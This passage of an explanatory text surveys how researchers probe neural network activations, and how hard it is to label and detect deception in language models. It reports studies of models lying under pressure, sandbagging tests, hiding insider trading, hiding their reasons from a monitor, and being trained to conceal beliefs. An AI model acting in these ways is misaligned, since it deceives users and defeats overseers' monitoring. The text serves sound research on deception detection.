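The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If the retrained probe still beats guessing on test inputs, something is wrong with the experiment, such as the same photographs appearing in both the training and test sets with the same shuffled labels. This control can't show whether the original probe detects horses or fields, because either kind of detector would pass it.

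Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address a different problem: a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". In their control task, each word in the vocabulary has a randomly chosen tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on new sentences only by memorising each word's tag and identifying the word. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

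| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

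*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what the control task measures. Its method, which probes a language model with a prompt, scored 74% on a control task of this kind. By selectivity, it therefore looked like the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random tags don't guarantee that the activations lack the information, because activations that identify the word also determine its random tag.

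High selectivity doesn't rule out a correlated feature either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. The field detector is a counterexample. A probe trained with a random label for each photograph would score about 50% on new photographs, so the field detector has a high selectivity of 35 points. Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of words but are less clearly applicable to whole sentences. Photographs present the same difficulty, because they don't recur in the test set as words do.

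If a concept's labels are known to correlate with another feature, a control can preserve that correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes on activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether patching an activation into the model will succeed. Activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks every other link. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

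In the horse example, researchers would shuffle the labels among the 55 photographs with a field, and separately among the 45 without one. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still score 85% by learning that fields go with horses, so a probe trained on the real labels has to beat 85% rather than 50%.

Probes on simpler inputs provide another baseline. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained version of the network, which still received ELMo's trained word representations, reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech. A probe on the trained network's second layer reached 96.6%, so by accuracy alone, training that layer added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. They suggest that probes on the untrained network mostly identify each word and assign its usual tag, while the second layer makes parts of speech easier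 to identify but individual words harder to identify.

Garg turns such baselines into a scale. The "floor" is what a simple description of the input predicts, and the "ceiling" is what the full input could predict. The probe's result is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the baseline for "horse" is the 85% accuracy that fields alone provide and the maximum is 100%, a probe with 90% accuracy covers a third of the range between them. The 87% accuracy that averaged input embeddings reached for "ambition" is the same kind of baseline.

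Garg applied the scale to published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. The probes scored 94% to 98%, but a classifier that counted short sequences in the conversation text scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. Probes for whether a statement is true outperformed the text classifier by a wider margin. After training on statements that compare numbers, they correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the text classifier.

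That last comparison works because the wording that correlated with truth in the training set no longer does in the test set. Researchers can deliberately break such a correlation by testing on equal numbers of horses in fields, horses elsewhere, empty fields and other scenes. Matched pairs serve the same purpose. The table shows how perfect detectors of fields and of horses would perform in each test.

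| Test | Detector of fields | Detector of horses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test set | 85% | 100% |
| Lead over random labels | 35 points | 50 points |
| Lead over labels shuffled within "field" and "no field" | 0 points | 15 points |
| Test set with all four combinations equally common | 50% | 100% |

Only the last two tests reveal the field detector, and both require someone to have thought of fields and labelled them. The concept might also be correlated with other features, such as fences, which the tests would miss unless someone labelled those too.

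### Present or used

Even when a probe passes all these tests, researchers disagree about what its accuracy means. Some think it shows only that the activations contain information about horses, while others think it shows that the network uses the concept to perform its task. Belinkov traces the stronger view to early work that took linear probes to reveal the features a network relies on.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that probes can detect a concept even when it doesn't help a network with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in other sentences 78–83% of the time, about as well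 as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings that the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full data, starting with random embeddings cut the probes' accuracy on tense from 75–84% to 60–63%.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the network's activations and see how its output changes. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects, and the researchers concluded that probes can find features the model uses.

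Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reached a less favourable conclusion by removing information from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe on the activations, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

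| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT seems to use parts of speech at this point but not the starts of phrases, although a probe can find both. The last row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations ruins its predictions.

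Even the result for phrases depends on the setting. In this experiment BERT had access to the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is tiny, but it is now in the expected direction.

In one recent study, a truth probe matched some features that the model's answers depended on and others that mattered less. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then made two rankings, one by how closely each feature matched the probe's vector and one by how strongly the model's answer depended on it. Only about 12%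 of the top features were the same in both rankings. Deleting shared features switched 13% to 27% of the answers between true and false, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe switched 6%, and deleting random features switched 1%.

Part of this gap exists because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5% when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. But even the probe-only features had more effect than random ones, so the probe's vector had some relevance to the model's behaviour.

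*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes were informative. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, with a size of 33 percentage points, but had no detectable effect in BAGEL. The study therefore requires evidence from interventions as well as probes.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, though. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations at any single position never transferred the task to another prompt. Replacing them at nearly all positions at once did transfer it, so the model was using the information but had so many copies that changing one made no difference.

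Ambiguous labels also affect interventions. If a vector for "horse" is partly a vector for "field", deleting it removes both, and a network that then fails to recognise horses may have been relying on the field. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the correct labels back to the model after the deletion and retraining its final layer. For parts of speech, word prediction recovered fully, which suggests that the missing property could account for the damage. They acknowledge that the deletion may also have removed other information, which the model can compensate for once it has the labels. In the horse photographs, for example, the correct label for "horse" also correctly predicts whether there is a field 85% of the time.

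## Concepts that depend on the model as well as the input

Whether a photograph shows a yellow belly doesn't depend on which network processes it. Researchers can therefore build a dataset for such a concept once and use it to probe many networks, as *What are They Thinking?* does with its texts about ambition and envy. But whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

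### One transcript, two labels

Suppose two language models get the same system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation), which describes them as working for a travel agent that sells flights to Sydney. A user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and both models answer "Sydney". Model A answers "Canberra" whenever researchers ask it without the system prompt. Model B learned the wrong answer in training and answers "Sydney" however they put the question. Only model A's reply looks like a lie, even though the two transcripts are identical.

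*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition classifies the possible replies as follows, assuming that each model intends the user to believe what it says.

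| Reply | Model A (believes Canberra) | Model B (believes Sydney) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sydney" | lie | honest mistake |
| "Canberra" | honest and correct | lie that happens to be true |

The labelling function therefore needs a second argument. Write s for the statement in transcript x, and b_f for what model f believes about the same question. Then

c(x, f) = 1 if s ≠ b_f and f intends the reader to believe s, and 0 otherwise.

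The probe dataset consists of pairs (f_u(x), c(x, f)), so changing the model changes the labels as well as the activations. For any one model, c(x, f) depends only on x, and researchers can train a probe as usual. But a labeller who has only the transcript can't work out the label. Further training can also change what a model believes, which makes the old labels unreliable even for a new version of the same model.

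### Four meanings of "true"

A label of "true" can mean that a statement is true in the world, that the model believes it, that a character in the text asserts it, or that people generally accept it. For example, a model might process a story in which a grandfather tells a child that bats are blind, that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and that there is a ghost in the attic. The story is set in a town whose mayor, Anna Berg, lost an election after the model's training ended.

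| Statement | True in the world | Believed by the model | Asserted by the grandfather | Generally accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bats are blind. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goldfish can remember things for months. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna Berg is the mayor. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| There is a ghost in the attic. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No two columns in the table are the same, so its statements can separate the four meanings. Statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" each usually get the same label under all four, so a probe trained on them could detect any of the four. Only statements like those in the table can separate the meanings, and the mayor's row requires the researchers to know about a mistake the model makes. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) write that there is currently no well-defined procedure for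 labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows.

### Where the labels have come from

Researchers have used several substitutes for c(x, f).

| Source of the label | What it marks | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of true and false facts | Truth in the world | Whether the model knows the fact |
| An instruction to be honest or dishonest | What the model was told to do | Whether it did so |
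| A role-play scenario | Whether the character says something false | Whether the model means to mislead anyone |
| A person or model judging the transcript | Whether the reply looks dishonest | What the model believes |
| A comparison with the model's neutral answers | Whether the model contradicts itself | Whether its belief changed in between |

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's list of true and false statements (2023) is a common source of factual labels. Despite the title of their paper, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", the labels mark whether each statement is true in the world, not whether the model is lying. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later found that probes trained on this data misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe for truth that marks "Paris is in France" true should mark "Paris is not in France" false.

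Ren and colleagues' benchmark, MASK, compares a model's statements with its answers to neutral questions. It has about 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A judge model records which answer each response gives, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers conflict, the model is treated as having no belief, and its statement can't count as a lie. On 150 examples, the final labels matched labels based on the researchers' own readings 86.4% of the time.

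Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60), so labels for factual truth can't replace labels for honesty.

### Probes trained on instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a well-known deception probe in "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (2025), using labels that come from instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the design and build on it:

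1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply after a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Then insert the same statement after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations for each token of the reply except the last five, which usually settle whether the statement is true.
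4. Train a linear probe to predict which of the two prompts came first.

The model doesn't write these replies, and many of the statements labelled deceptive are true. The label depends only on the system prompt, so it is always correct about the prompt but may not mark deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless got good results on replies that the model wrote itself, in scenarios where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test ("sandbagging"). The probe's area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.96. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

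Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, which is much smaller than the Llama model in the original work. Across ten datasets, the probe's average AUC was 0.689. On sandbagging it was 0.518, and on the part of MASK that tests well-known facts it was 0.374, so honest replies usually got higher scores than lies. In one example, the system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

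They then wrote other pairs of prompts, including 16 that each target one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies.

| Probe | Average AUC on the ten datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Original pair of prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted pair for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 |

The last figure is probably too optimistic, because the best probe was chosen on the same data used to test it. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. In a fairer test, the researchers generated a dataset for each kind of deception and used the probe designed for that kind. This probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases.

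Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the design would produce much the same pattern even if the model had no intent to deceive, because both classes contain the same facts and the probe can learn only how the prompts differ.

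*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on contrasting prompts detect that a model has been instructed to deceive, whether or not it does. Such a probe could still be a useful warning, but it can't distinguish a model that obeys the instruction from one that ignores it. Probes trained only on plainly worded examples also failed after trivial changes of style, but adding four styles to the training data made them work on styles they hadn't been trained on.

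### Are there any good examples of deception?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception. A system deceives strategically when it tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires transcripts that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and the paper gives three reasons why existing datasets don't provide them.

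Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. An observer could find out more by checking whether the dog gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical.

The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly, and the summaries would be the same either way.

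Role-play causes a different problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to report to the President after a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline, then had him swear that all the documents were safe. MASK's procedure would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying. They also asked several models how plausible such prompts were in real use, and all but one rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

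A prompt may also change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, although telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked after a MASK prompt. They infer that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case saying so was honest. They think it unlikely that Gemini was simply obeying its system prompt, because it gave up the identity easily when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen".

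Ren and colleagues had tried to prevent both problems by avoiding obviously fictional settings and prompts that offer "new evidence". But *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK has no belief questions for one of its six kinds of prompt, in which the system prompt supplies the facts. Labels for these prompts, including the secret service example, therefore depend on the assumption that the model believes those facts.

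MASK's labels can also miss deception because each covers only one proposition. In one example, church staff know their building has a rodent infestation. Asked whether the staff know of any rodents, the model says yes, but invents the reassuring detail that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the reply honest because the model told the truth about what the staff know. Smith and colleagues had a language model judge whole transcripts, and its labels often differed from MASK's. Smith and colleagues frequently agreed with the judge, but they point out that MASK is meant to compare how often models lie, which is possible even if some labels are wrong.

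The loan example shows that even a complete transcript may not be enough to determine the label. The evidence on role-play is weaker because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a model that calls a prompt implausible when asked may not have treated it as fiction while answering. Role-play also matters less for some purposes. For example, a customer who believes a false claim from a chatbot playing a spokesperson has been misled, whatever the chatbot intended.

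### Labels that researchers can check

The simplest response is to choose a narrower concept that doesn't involve intent. In *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 dataset by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, a model lies when it says something it believes to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from this dataset. In these transcripts, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. Because this label depends on the model, the study trains a separate probe for each of its four models.

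Smith and colleagues object that role-play and changes of belief affect this concept too. Researchers can avoid the objection by narrowing the concept again to "the reply contradicts the model's neutral answer". Anyone can check whether a reply does this, but a probe trained on the narrower concept detects contradictions, and calling it a lie detector brings back the original problem. The narrower concept also leaves out deception by true statements, such as answering a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

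Another reply is to look at a model's actions for evidence of what it believes. If a coding agent reports that its program works, then spends its next ten steps trying to repair it, the repairs are good evidence that it didn't believe the report. Conversations rarely provide such evidence, because the model only produces text in them. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying agents for this reason, although they warn that behaviour in realistic settings has more possible explanations.

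They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector probably works. However, the detector might have learned something specific to the game, such as which role a player has, so the researchers would also have to test it on other games.

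The most ambitious reply is to train a model to hold a known belief or keep a known secret. Researchers can train a model on many documents that treat an invented fact as true, but Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. Testing for a belief is harder still in a model also trained to hide it. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues partly solved this problem by choosing secrets that affect the model's other behaviour. For example, one of their models acts on a belief about the user's gender without revealing it.

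Cooney (2026) takes this approach furthest in *Did you lie?*, which uses 13 reasoning models trained to have hidden beliefs. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Cooney used it to verify the beliefs and showed that they carried over to new tasks. He then compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities the model assigns to words, and a language model that judges the chain of thought.

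When 31 other models were prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The probes and the probability-based classifier did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only the judge still did well, averaging 82% accuracy across the two classes. Part of its success comes from how Cooney verified the beliefs, because his method favours beliefs that are readable in the chain of thought. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

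This answers part of Smith and colleagues' argument, because the labels now rest on checked beliefs. It also gives a reason to distrust good results on prompted lies. But labels based on a chain of thought exclude any deception that the model doesn't write down, and Smith and colleagues expect such unwritten deception to matter more as models improve.

### Searching for truth without labels

Before most of these datasets existed, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels, because human labels contain mistakes and nobody can supply them for questions that only the model can answer. They searched for a direction in the activations that has the logical properties of truth, such as that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

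Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researchers standardise the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe whose output p lies between 0 and 1 to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

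summed over all questions. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

Averaged over six models and ten datasets, the method was 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to give wrong answers. The method still needs some labels, because its loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". The loss is the same if every output changes from p to 1 − p (in the symmetrical version that Farquhar and colleagues use). In the experiments, the researchers used the known answers to decide which side was which.

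Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group of researchers on the forum LessWrong, describes this as searching for a concept by the relations it satisfies. The concept is still a function of the input, as in the AlphaZero study, but nobody needs to know its values in advance. He suggests adding relations such as the rules of logic and probability. One limitation he sees is that, in a similar search for a model's preferences, many quantities besides the intended one would satisfy the same relations.

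Farquhar and colleagues prove that truth has the same problem. For any yes-or-no property h of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has zero loss, because its two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0. A probe for truth therefore can't get a lower loss than a probe for any other property of the questions. A linear probe can't compute every such property from the activations, so the proof doesn't show which one the method will find in practice.

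The experiments used prompts containing a film review and a statement that the review was positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50% for contrast-consistent search and for two simpler unsupervised methods. The simpler methods and many runs of contrast-consistent search separated the prompts by the added word instead.

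In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers caution that the probes might instead be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

Burns argued that only a few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Adding Hänni's further relations wouldn't exclude features that represent the beliefs of a character who reasons consistently.

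The relation between a statement and its negation may have contributed little to the method's effectiveness. Scott Emmons (2023) found that a standard technique for finding the main direction of variation, applied to the differences between paired activations, was 97–98% as effective, even though it ignores that relation. Deception researchers still commonly use contrasting pairs of texts, but Goldowsky-Dill, Natarajan and their colleagues also used labels to train their probes.

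Farquhar and colleagues called for test cases in which researchers know what the model knows. Models like Cooney's could provide such cases if the test questions also separated the model's belief from the accepted answer and from the opinions of characters in the prompt. These questions could test whether an unsupervised method finds the model's belief, which ordinary factual questions can't do.
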